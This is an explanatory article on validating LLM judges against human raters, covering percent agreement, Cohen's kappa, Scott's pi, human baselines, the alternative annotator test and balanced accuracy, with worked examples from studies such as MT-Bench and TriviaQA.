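# Validating LLM judges against human raters with agreement statistics

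## What an LLM judge is and how its agreement with people is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades or compares the outputs of other models in place of a person. It receives a question and one or more answers, and returns a score, a pass or fail, or a choice of the better answer. Before relying on a judge, developers and researchers usually check how often its verdicts match those of human raters on the same answers. The result is an agreement statistic, a single number that measures how closely two sets of labels match.

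Some outputs don't need a judge, because a program can run tests on code or compare a short answer with a key. Essays, summaries and replies to customers have no key, and the older automatic measures handle them badly. BLEU and ROUGE, for example, score a text by the words it shares with a reference text. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, that these measures often miss meaning and can break when the phrasing or format changes. Simple matching rules can fail even on numbers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a benchmark whose grader penalised "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…".

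Human experts remain the usual standard, but they are slow and expensive. In a small pilot by Dev and colleagues, three people without special training in writing needed about five hours to grade 47 school essays. The best LLM grader in the study matched or beat such non-experts in several cases, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. An LLM judge can also give written reasons for its verdict, unlike a word-overlap score.

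### Three forms of judge

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compares LLM verdicts with human ones and distinguishes three forms of LLM judge. One of its arithmetic questions shows the differences. Benjamin buys five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The correct total is $280, but one chatbot answered $115 and another $295.

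In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In one example, GPT-4, the OpenAI model that was the study's main judge, picked an answer of $295. It called the answer accurate and added 100, 90 and 90 to get 295. When the researchers asked GPT-4 the same question without showing it the two answers, it got the correct total of 280.

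In single answer grading, or pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer and either scores it, often from 1 to 10, or marks it as a pass or fail. Here the judge would see only the $295 answer and would have to notice the wrong total without another answer for comparison.

In reference-guided grading, the prompt also contains a reference solution, in this case $280, and the judge compares the answer with it. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten mathematics questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference answer, it did so in 3 of 20, although GPT-4 had written the reference itself in a separate step.

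A reference can be added to either of the other two forms, so in practice there are two basic designs, each with or without a reference. Today's models would probably answer the question about Benjamin's books correctly, but the forms have not changed much. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the same three forms and recommends a reference for factual tasks where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

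The choice between pairwise comparison and single scores depends partly on how many verdicts each requires. Comparing every pair takes 15 verdicts per question for six models and 190 for twenty, whereas single scoring takes one per answer. Pairwise comparison also doesn't work when there is only one answer to grade. However, a single score may miss a small difference between two good answers, and Zheng and colleagues expect absolute scores to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge model changes.

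### Comparing the judge with people

The basic validation is the same for every form. The evaluator samples items, each consisting of one answer or one pair of answers. People label the items, the judge labels the same items without seeing the human labels, and the evaluator compares the two sets of labels.

The possible labels depend on the type of judge. A pass-or-fail judge has two labels, a pairwise judge has three if it may declare a tie, and a judge that scores on a ten-point scale has ten. Evaluators can also convert one kind of label into another. For instance, they can turn two single scores into a pairwise verdict by choosing the response with the higher score.

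The simplest case has one human rater, one judge and two labels. The counts below come from a worked example in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), in which a human rater and a judge each marked the same 100 answers as pass or fail.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Human fails | 20 | 30 | 50 |
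| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

This table is a confusion matrix: it counts each combination of human label and judge label. The two raters agree on the 40 answers that both pass and the 30 that both fail. Percent agreement is the share of items on which they give the same label:

percent agreement = (40 + 30) / 100 = 0.70

Some papers call this figure exact match, or accuracy if they treat the human label as the truth.

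The matrix also shows that the judge is more lenient than the human, since it passed 20 answers that the human failed and failed only 10 that the human passed. If those two counts were swapped, the judge would be the stricter rater, but percent agreement would still be 0.70. The two chance-corrected statistics below would not change either, which is one reason Rao and Callison-Burch want researchers to publish the matrix along with any single number.

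### Correcting for chance

Two raters who label at random will still agree some of the time. How often depends on the task, so raw agreement percentages are hard to compare between studies. Artstein and Poesio give two reasons for this in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), a standard survey of agreement statistics.

Raters who pick labels at random with equal probability agree on half of the items when there are two labels, but on only a third when there are three. A pairwise judge that may declare ties therefore has a lower rate of chance agreement than one that must pick a winner.

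The balance of the labels also affects how often raters agree by chance. Suppose two raters assign two labels at random, each giving the common label to 95 percent of items. On average, both will use the common label on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent of items and the rare one on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent, so they will agree on 90.5 percent. An observed agreement of 90 percent would then be slightly worse than chance.

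Chance agreement is the agreement two raters would reach if each kept their own label frequencies but labelled items at random. In the matrix above, the human passes 50 percent of answers and the judge passes 60 percent. If the judge handed out its passes blindly, 60 percent of the human's 50 passes would also get a pass from the judge, which makes 30 answers. Of the human's 50 fails, the judge would fail 40 percent, which makes 20. That is 50 agreements in 100 by luck alone. As proportions:

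chance agreement = (0.50 × 0.60) + (0.50 × 0.40) = 0.50

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is agreement above chance as a share of the most possible above chance:

kappa = (percent agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

The raters could have agreed on up to 50 more items than chance predicts, and they agreed on 20 more. Kappa is 1 when they agree on every item, 0 when they agree exactly as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

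Scott's pi, which is five years older, uses the same formula. Only the chance term differs. Instead of keeping each rater's own frequencies, Scott pooled them. The human gave 50 passes and the judge 60, so 110 of the 200 labels are passes, a rate of 0.55. Chance agreement is then the probability that two labels drawn at these pooled rates coincide:

chance agreement for pi = 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.3025 + 0.2025 = 0.505

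pi = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

Pi is 0.39 and kappa is 0.40 only because pi's chance agreement is 0.005 higher. With two labels, that difference is always half the square of the gap between the two pass rates, here half of 0.10². Kappa and pi would be equal if the human and the judge had passed the same share of answers. Otherwise, pi is always lower.

The gap between kappa and pi grows as the judge's pass rate moves further from the human's. Suppose the judge passed all 50 of the answers that the human passed and 30 of those that the human failed. They would still agree on 70 answers, and kappa would still be 0.40, but pi would fall to about 0.34 because the judge now passes 80 percent of answers while the human passes 50 percent.

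Artstein and Poesio explain the difference as two interpretations of "chance". Kappa's chance term describes the two specific raters and their habits, while pi's describes any two raters drawn from the same pool. Researchers disagree about which interpretation suits an LLM judge.

Other tasks call for other statistics:

- Fleiss' kappa is for three or more raters who label every item. Despite its name it extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, so a paper that reports "kappa" for a group of raters may well be reporting a form of pi.
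- Krippendorff's alpha also takes any number of raters, and it can handle missing labels and disagreements of different sizes.
- Weighted kappa is for two raters and labels that are not equally far apart, such as scores from 1 to 5, where confusing a 4 with a 5 should cost less than confusing a 1 with a 5.
- Rank correlation, usually Spearman's or Kendall's, is for graded scores when the evaluator wants to know whether the judge puts answers in the same order as people do.

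Rank correlation can be high even when the judge and people never give the same score. If people score four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, percent agreement is zero but the rank correlation is perfect. Rank correlation adds much less when there are only two labels. Rao and Callison-Burch show that on pass-or-fail data, Spearman's correlation, the tie-corrected version of Kendall's and the ordinary Pearson correlation are all equal (about 0.41 for the matrix above), so reporting all three gives no more information than reporting one.

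Kappa values are often described with adjectives from the statisticians Landis and Koch, who in 1977 labelled values from 0 to 0.2 "slight", up to 0.4 "fair", up to 0.6 "moderate", up to 0.8 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". The judge in the example has a kappa of 0.40, on the boundary between fair and moderate. These cut-offs are a convention that Landis and Koch did not derive from anything. Researchers in content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, have followed a stricter convention from Klaus Krippendorff, which counts values above 0.8 as good and allows only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8, a range that Landis and Koch would call "substantial". Artstein and Poesio call it "little more than a black art" to decide what level of agreement is adequate for a given purpose.

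### Reliability and validity

Agreement statistics measure reliability, which is how consistently raters, or repeated runs of one rater, give the same labels. Reliability is different from validity, which is whether the labels measure the quality the evaluator wants to measure.

If a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too high, a person who weighs 70 kilos will get a reading of 72 every time. The scale is reliable, but it is not a valid measure of that person's weight. A second scale with the same fault would agree with the first, though both would be wrong. Either scale could still show who in a household is heaviest, so validity depends on the use as well as the instrument. If a scale's readings vary by five kilos, no single reading can be trusted. For this reason Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition of validity. They also warn that reliability does not guarantee validity,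 because two witnesses to an event may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

An evaluator can measure an LLM judge's reliability without human labels by running the judge twice. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers, then gave it the same pairs in the opposite order. Its verdicts were consistent in 65 percent of cases. Adding three sample judgments to the prompt raised this to 77.5 percent. The researchers still used the original prompt for their main experiments, partly because the longer one cost four times as much and because a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

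The same distinction applies between two raters, as the bookstore question shows. If a hurried human rater had also accepted $295 as the correct total, the human and GPT-4 would have agreed on one more item, raising their percent agreement, even though Benjamin actually spent $280.

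## Collecting human labels and setting the human baseline

A judge that matches a person on 70 percent of items could be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how often two people would match each other. Evaluators therefore often report a human baseline, the agreement among human raters, next to the judge's figure. This practice comes from Zheng and colleagues, who found in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

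### The MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena study

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. In one question, the first turn asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and the second asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with A. Six models answered the questions: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude-v1, and three smaller models, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B.

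Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 raters, most of them graduate students, and paid each $20 for judging 20 questions. For each question, a rater saw two anonymous answers and voted on the first turn, then on the second. Raters could skip up to five questions they were not confident about, and for some questions they could see a reference solution. This produced about 3,000 votes. The researchers call the raters experts because they were more skilled than average crowd workers, but they were not specialists in each question's subject.

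The second source of votes was Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor puts one question to two anonymous models and picks the better answer. The researchers sampled 3,000 of about 30,000 votes. Each conversation has only one vote, from the visitor who held it, so the Arena data can show how often a judge agrees with users but can't supply a human baseline.

Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen raters, one of each type, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. For the human baseline, the two raters are different people. GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a win only if it picked the same answer both times. If its verdict changed with the order, they recorded a tie. The first-turn results on MT-Bench were:

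| | Ties included | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and humans | 66% of 1,343 votes | 85% of 859 votes |
| Humans with each other | 63% of 721 votes | 81% of 479 votes |

The figures for the second turn were similar, although with ties included, humans agreed with each other slightly more often (67 percent) than GPT-4 agreed with them (66 percent). The study's best-known claim, that GPT-4 reaches over 80 percent agreement with humans and so matches the level of agreement between humans, relies on the figures that exclude ties.

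### Ties, easy items and small samples

Dropping ties raises agreement partly because chance agreement is higher with two labels than with three. It also removes the items on which a judge did not settle on a winner, and a weak judge has more of those. The Chatbot Arena results below show how much this matters. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the share of all votes on which the judge and the user picked the same winner.

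| Judge | Agreement, ties included | Agreement, ties dropped | Votes left | Same winner, share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 1,944 of 3,066 | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 1,567 of 3,061 | 42% |
| Claude-v1 | 53% | 84% | 1,475 of 3,062 | 40% |

GPT-4 is 11 points ahead of Claude-v1 with ties included, but only three points ahead without them. Claude-v1 was very sensitive to order, and its verdicts were consistent in only 24 percent of cases in the swap test, compared with 65 percent for GPT-4. Many of Claude-v1's verdicts therefore became ties, and dropping ties left it with the pairs it found easy. An evaluator who saw only Claude-v1's 84 percent agreement without ties would not know that, on more than half of the items, either the judge had failed to name a winner or the user had declared a tie.

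Ties on MT-Bench also arose differently for human raters and GPT-4. The researchers asked the raters to use the tie button sparingly but did not ask this of GPT-4, and they added a tie whenever GPT-4's verdicts conflicted. Some of the disagreement in the column with ties may therefore reflect these rules rather than different opinions about the answers.

The choice of items can change the agreement rate almost as much as the tie rule. Zheng and colleagues calculated agreement separately for each pair of models, excluding ties, and found that it ranged from 70 percent for models of similar strength to nearly 100 percent for models far apart. An average of 85 percent therefore depends on how many unevenly matched pairs are in the sample, and a set that included both GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B had many. A developer testing whether a new version of a product is slightly better than the last one should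 expect agreement closer to 70 percent.

Sampling error is another reason for caution about the four-point lead over the human baseline. If every vote is treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 859 + 0.81 × 0.19 / 479) ≈ 0.022

GPT-4's lead of 0.04 is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since the votes are not independent when the same 80 questions, the same answers and the same raters recur. The data are consistent with GPT-4 agreeing with people about as often as people agree with each other, or several points more often, so they don't establish that it was ahead.

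The raters were not fully independent of the judge. When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, the website showed GPT-4's reasoning, and the rater could call it reasonable but keep the vote, call it reasonable and ask to change the vote, or call it wrong. Raters found the reasoning reasonable in 75 percent of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34 percent.

Appendix C of the study describes the buttons but does not specify whether clicking the second one changed the recorded vote. If it did, and 34 percent of the disagreements became agreements, 85 percent agreement afterwards would imply only about 77 percent beforehand, which is below the human baseline of 81 percent. If the researchers kept the original votes, the effect on agreement would be much smaller, but a rater who has just read several of GPT-4's explanations may still start to apply its criteria to later questions.

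### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

It may seem odd that a judge could agree with people more than they agree with each other, but this can happen without any special insight on the judge's part. Suppose there are two possible labels and each of two raters matches the majority view on 90 percent of items, with independent errors. They agree when both match the majority or when both miss it:

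0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82

A judge that always gave the majority answer would agree with each human rater on 90 percent of items, eight points above the human baseline of 82 percent. The gap arises because both people in a human comparison can depart from the majority answer, while this judge never does. It shrinks if the raters tend to make the same errors, because shared errors count as agreement.

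Zheng and colleagues give a smaller example. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. The researchers therefore also compared each rater with the majority vote on the same item, counting an even split as half an agreement. With ties excluded, raters matched the majority 90 percent of the time on the first turn, which the researchers treat as the upper bound for GPT-4.

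That 90 percent should not be read as a typical rater's accuracy, because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. With two raters per item, both match the "majority" when they agree, and each gets half a point when they don't. Human agreement of 81 percent is therefore enough to produce a score of 0.81 + 0.19 / 2, or about 90 percent. This is still a fair upper limit for the judge, which can match only one of two raters who disagree. GPT-4's 85 percent was about halfway between the human baseline of 81 percent and this limit.

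### The alternative annotator test

Comparing two averages by eye leaves open how close the judge has to be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison into a statistical test with a yes-or-no answer. The test checks whether the judge represents a group of raters about as well as one of its own members does. It needs at least three raters and works as follows:

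1. The raters and the judge label the same random sample of items.
2. The evaluator sets one rater aside. For each item, the evaluator calculates the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the excluded rater.
3. The evaluator counts how often the judge did at least as well as the excluded rater, and how often the excluded rater did at least as well as the judge. Items on which they did equally well count for both.
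4. A paired t-test checks whether the judge's rate is higher than the rater's rate minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper and faster the judge is. With fewer than 30 items, the evaluator uses a different test that does not assume normally distributed data.
5. The evaluator repeats this for every rater and corrects the results for the number of tests.
6. If the judge wins against at least half of the raters, it passes.

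Suppose that in a sample of 100 items, the judge matches the other raters better than the excluded rater does on 12 items, worse on 18 and equally well on 70. The judge is at least as good on 82% of items and the rater on 88%, a difference of 0.06 in the rater's favor. Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 0.2 for expert raters, because experts are expensive. The standard error is about 0.055, so the test statistic is (0.06 − 0.20) / 0.055, or roughly −2.6, and the judge wins this comparison. With the allowance of 0.1 recommended for crowd workers, the statistic is about −0.7 and the judge does not win.

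A judge that passes may therefore still be worse than most raters, but probably by less than the allowance. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. The researchers accept any allowance the evaluator can justify, so the evaluator should set it before seeing the results.

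They tried six models on ten datasets, one of which came from MT-Bench. No model passed on the MT-Bench data, including GPT-4o, a successor to the judge that Zheng and colleagues used. With an allowance of 0.2 and a simple prompt, no model won against any of the three expert raters. Taking more items did not help. This result is much less favourable than 85 against 81 percent, but it comes from only 120 items with about two raters each, so setting one rater aside usually left only one person to compare with.

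A judge can also do well on the test by mostly giving the most common label. On SummEval, a set of rated summaries, the small open model Mistral-7B had the best average rate in step 3, although its scores barely correlated with the human ones (0.12). For consistency, one of the four qualities rated, the raters gave the top score 89 percent of the time, and Mistral gave it about as often. Calderon and colleagues suggest testing each quality separately and giving rare labels more weight.

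Many datasets don't meet the requirement that the same people label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by replacing labels instead of raters. It repeatedly resamples the items and draws a few human labels for each, usually three. It then swaps one of these for the judge's label and uses Krippendorff's alpha to compare the panel's agreement before and after. By default, disagreement may rise by no more than 10 percent. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel's alpha may fall to about 0.56.

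Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judge passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the default prompt, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. Success depended mainly on the dataset, so passing on one task is weak evidence that a judge will pass on another. They recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, since a judge can't preserve a shared opinion if the raters don't have one.

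### Distance from the human average

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, use a different baseline. They asked 54 models to score 1,994 answers against reference answers as wrong, partly right or right, and three trained people scored the same answers. The average Cohen's kappa between two humans was 0.801. For each model that correlated well enough with the human scores, they averaged its kappa with the three people and converted it into a z-score:

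z = (judge's kappa − average human kappa) / spread of the human kappas

Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if its z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if its z is above 1. Twenty-three models were human-like and four were super-consistent. A human-like judge is meant to blend in with a group of people. Han and colleagues leave open whether the super-consistent models are more reliable than individual raters or merely ignore subtleties. The majority example above fits both readings. A judge that filters out individual slips would score above the human average, but so might one that follows the majority and misses good minority opinions.

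The z-scores are fragile because the spread in the denominator comes from only three numbers, one for each pair of people. This spread measures how much agreement varies between pairs, not how uncertain the judge's kappa is. If the three pairs agreed almost equally well, the spread would be close to zero, and a judge could fail over a trivial difference in kappa.

The published scores also don't match a human average of 0.801. Qwen3-30B has a kappa of 0.780 and a z of −0.04, so the zero point must be near 0.78. The highest judge kappa was 0.813, and the other scores imply a spread of 0.02 to 0.03, so none of the four super-consistent models would have reached a z of 1 if measured from 0.801. The raw kappas are more informative. By that measure, the best judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and many others were a few hundredths behind.

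### One expert or the majority

When experts disagree, agreement with them can be defined in several ways. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* and used 13 of them to compare rates of agreement with experts, which ranged from 0.66 to 0.96. In one study, the same judge scored 0.83 if it had to match at least one expert and 0.51 if it had to match the majority.

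That study is by Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025), in *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*. Four medical experts compared 246 pairs of summaries, choosing the better one or a tie, and GPT-4 did the same. All four experts agreed on only 19.2 percent of the pairs. Leaving abstentions aside, the experts gave at least two of the three possible verdicts on the other 80.8 percent, so even a random guess would match someone there at least two times in three. Overall, guessing would match at least one expert at least 60 percent of the time:

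0.192 × 1/3 + 0.808 × 2/3 ≈ 0.60

Compared with that figure, 0.83 is less impressive than it first appears. Matching at least one expert also becomes easier with every expert added, especially if the experts disagree. Matching one expert could be a reasonable standard if any expert's opinion is acceptable, but it doesn't show that the judge can replace the panel.

Majority labels avoid this problem, but the judge and the human baseline should then both be measured against a majority. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, checked three judging tasks on 135 items each against the majority of five experts. The kappas were 0.77 to 0.84, and each fell within the range of kappas between pairs of experts. But matching a majority is easier than matching one person. In the earlier example, raters who agreed with each other on 82 percent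 of items matched the majority on 90 percent. A judge that matched the majority on 82 percent would equal the agreement between raters but be less accurate than either of them. A fairer baseline compares each expert with the majority of the others.

### Decisions before labelling

The raters should be people whose judgment the LLM judge is meant to replace. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with the researchers' own first-turn votes 92 percent of the time, excluding ties, compared with 85 percent for the recruited raters, so validating against the researchers alone would have made GPT-4 look seven points better. Training also matters. Han and colleagues admitted raters to the main task only after they reached 80 percent accuracy in a pilot, which probably contributed to the study's high human baseline. Omar and colleagues warn that a judge can pass on the whole pool while disagreeing with a smaller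 group, so if the judge will serve groups with different preferences, evaluators should recruit enough raters from each to test them separately.

Two raters per item are enough to measure human agreement, but not to settle disagreements by majority vote. Three raters always produce a majority when there are only two labels, and they make the alternative annotator test possible. Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 items were often enough for this test with an allowance of 0.2, and 100 to 150 with an allowance of 0.1. A plain percentage is still imprecise with that many items, since 85 percent agreement on 100 independent items has a margin of error of about seven points.

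The items should be a random sample of what the judge will grade in practice, including close cases. Recording which models wrote the answers lets evaluators report close and lopsided pairs separately. The human baseline and the judge's score should come from the same items. The evaluation plan should include rules for ties, skips and abstentions, and the raters and the judge should receive the same instructions. If raters can skip hard items, evaluators should report the number skipped.

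Raters should not see the judge's verdict or reasoning until all their labels are final. Chen and colleagues also hid which model had written each summary and shuffled the order, for both the experts and the judge. If evaluators want to know whether the judge's reasoning would change raters' minds, they can show it to them afterwards, store the new labels separately and calculate agreement from the original labels.

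## Choosing the agreement statistic

Percent agreement is easy to understand, but it can make very different judges look alike. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary et al., 2024) showed this on a task so simple that people almost never disagreed about the right label. Researchers still disagree about which statistic to use instead.

### Thirteen judges on quiz questions

Thakur and colleagues took 400 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with lists of accepted answers. Nine models answered the questions, and 13 judges marked every answer as correct or incorrect. Eleven judges were LLMs whose prompts included the accepted answers. The other two were text-matching rules. "Exact match" marks an answer correct if it is identical to an accepted one, and "contains" marks it correct if an accepted answer appears anywhere in it.

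On a sample of 1,200 answers, three human raters agreed with their majority vote 98.5 percent of the time, with a Scott's pi of 0.96. The researchers then used one rater's labels for the rest of the study. Because the raters disagreed so rarely, nearly every mismatch between judge and human was the judge's mistake.

Percent agreement was high for almost all the judges, while pi separated them clearly. Llama-3 8B agreed with the human on over 80 percent of answers but had a pi of only 0.59. The human accepted about 70 percent of answers on average and Llama-3 8B about 83 percent, so they would have agreed on more than 60 percent by chance. The three best judges, Llama-3 70B, Llama-3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo, had a pi of 0.87 or 0.88, about 0.08 below the human figure.

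The researchers also compared the scores that each judge gave the nine models, where a model's score is the share of its answers that the judge accepted. Judges with over 90 percent agreement could still misstate a model's score by more than 10 points. When pi was above 0.80, the error was at most about 5 points.

On any one set of answers, the error in a judge's score can't exceed the share of answers on which it disagrees with the human, so 91 percent agreement limits the error to nine points. Larger errors were possible only because the agreement figures are averages over nine models, and a judge can do much worse on one model than on the others. The five-point limit also has exceptions. The human gave Llama-2 13B Chat a score of 56.5 percent, but Llama-3 70B gave it 64 percent and Llama-3.1 70B gave it 64.75, although both judges had an average pi of 0.88.

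### Kappa or pi

Thakur and colleagues used Cohen's kappa in the first version of their study and replaced it with Scott's pi in a later one. Appendix B explains that kappa's chance term partly adjusts for a difference in leniency between the judge and the human, and they consider that difference part of what they want to measure. Pi makes no such adjustment. But kappa assumes two specific raters with their own habits, which fits a human and an LLM.

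The choice between kappa and pi hardly matters in this study. Even for Llama-3 8B, which accepted 13 percentage points more answers than the human, the two would differ by only about 0.01. The formula for pi in Appendix F contains kappa's chance term, so the published values may be kappas. Replacing percent agreement with either statistic made a much larger difference.

### Good rankings from weak judges

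Some judges with a low pi still ranked the nine models almost exactly as the human did. The contains rule had a pi of 0.64 but a rank correlation of 0.99 with the human. Mistral 7B, a small open model, had a pi of 0.66 and a rank correlation of 0.98. GPT-4 Turbo's rank correlation was also 0.98, and Llama-3 70B's was 0.93.

The contains rule scored every model between 10 and 22 points too low, but because the errors all went in the same direction, it put only one neighbouring pair in the wrong order. Llama-3 70B gave much more accurate scores but put two pairs in the wrong order, partly because it was unusually lenient with Llama-2 13B Chat.

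Weak agreement can alter the ranking, however. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five LLM judges repeat 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models. Kappa with the human votes was between 0.05 and 0.30. It was this low partly because each comparison had only one human voter, and because the judges could declare ties while the sample contained no human ties.

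Kendall's rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.89 for two of the judges, 0.67 for two others and 0.17 for the fifth. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of 0.27, yet it favoured the same model as the voters in 22 of the 23 pairs where the voters had a statistically clear preference. GPT-6 Luna, with a kappa of 0.05, reached a clear verdict on 14 of those pairs and agreed with the voters on seven. An evaluator who wants a ranking therefore has to compare rankings directly.

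### The case against kappa

The main objection to kappa is that it depends on how common each label is. Suppose a judge passes 90 percent of the truly good answers (its sensitivity) and fails 90 percent of the truly bad ones (its specificity). It agrees with the true labels 90 percent of the time whatever the share of good answers, but its kappa changes with that share.

| Share of good answers | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
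|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 90% | 76% | 0.59 |
| 1% | 90% | 88% | 0.14 |

The judge makes errors at the same rates in every row, but someone who compared kappa or pi across two datasets could easily conclude that the judge had got worse.

Researchers disagree about whether to report kappa when labels are unbalanced. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it because its human validation sets are deliberately unbalanced, and reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) keeps kappa but adds percent agreement. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of chatbot replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, prefers kappa on the grounds that it handles unbalanced labels well.

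Kappa values are hard to compare across datasets with different label frequencies, but within one dataset kappa gives a judge no credit for always repeating the most common label. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a judge that always returns the negative label when 10 percent of the true labels are positive. It has 90 percent agreement but a kappa of 0.

The alternatives don't offer this protection. With two labels, PABAK is twice the percent agreement minus one, so the judge that never passes anything scores 0.80. AC1 uses a chance term that shrinks as labels become more unbalanced. It gives that judge 0.89, slightly more than the 0.87 it gives the judge with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity on the same data.

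Rare labels don't explain every low kappa. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of boundary violations by coding agents, reports that Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 for one kind of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare kinds. The paper mostly attributes the negative values to rarity, but rarity can only pull a positive kappa towards zero, not below it. With two labels, kappa is negative only if the judge flags a smaller share of real violations than of acceptable behaviour.

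Suppose a human flags one of 100 cases and the judge flags a different one. They agree on 98 percent of cases, kappa is −0.01, and the judge has missed the only violation. One violation is too little evidence to evaluate the judge with any statistic.

When two labels are perfectly balanced, 80 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.60. Li and colleagues cite a healthcare study with 80 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.59 to show what happens when one category dominates, but these figures alone don't show imbalance.

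### Balanced accuracy

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, propose treating the human label as the truth and averaging the judge's performance on good and bad answers:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

The judge in the table above has a balanced accuracy of 0.90 in every row, and a judge that always gives the same label gets 0.50. The proposal applies to single-answer grading. Labels in pairwise comparison are usually balanced already.

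Collot and colleagues start from the fact that developers often use a judge to compare how frequently different models do something. If a share x of a model's answers is truly good, the judge will on average pass this share:

measured rate = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

The measured difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. When sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent, J is 0.8, and a true gap of 10 points appears as 8. Balanced accuracy is J rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so both statistics rank judges in the same order.

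One of their examples compares two judges on 1,000 answers, of which 83 violate a safety policy. The kappas below are calculated from the published counts.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 |
| Acceptable answers wrongly flagged | 133 of 917 | 69 of 917 |
| Percent agreement | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

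Judge B scores higher on percent agreement and kappa, while judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy picked the judge that best ranked five models in 75 percent of cases, compared with 68 percent for ordinary accuracy. The simulation did not include kappa.

Youden's J measures how much of a true difference between models appears in a judge's measured rates, but not how much those rates vary by chance. In the example, a difference between two models would look about 25 percent larger with judge A than with judge B. But judge A also flags more answers, which raises the random variation in its measured rate by about 24 percent at this frequency of violations. With the same number of answers, the two judges would therefore be about equally good at telling two similar models apart.

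In another of the paper's examples, a fifth of the answers are violations. Judge A catches 25 percent of them and wrongly flags 2.5 percent of acceptable answers, while judge B catches 20 percent and wrongly flags none. Judge A has slightly higher balanced accuracy, 0.61 against 0.60. But judge B would be better at separating two similar models, because judge A's measurements would vary about 30 percent more while the differences it showed between models would be only 12.5 percent larger.

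The argument for J also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every model, a limitation that Collot and colleagues acknowledge. In the TriviaQA results, this assumption clearly fails for Gemma 2B, the weakest LLM judge by pi, which scored the base version of Llama-2 7B 17 points too high and Llama-2 13B Chat more than 15 points too low.

### What a single number leaves out

Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on LLM judges and found that many important choices behind the agreement figures went unstated. With two labels, the phi coefficient, the Matthews correlation coefficient, and the Pearson, Spearman and tie-corrected Kendall correlations are all equal, so a table with all five shows the same number five times.

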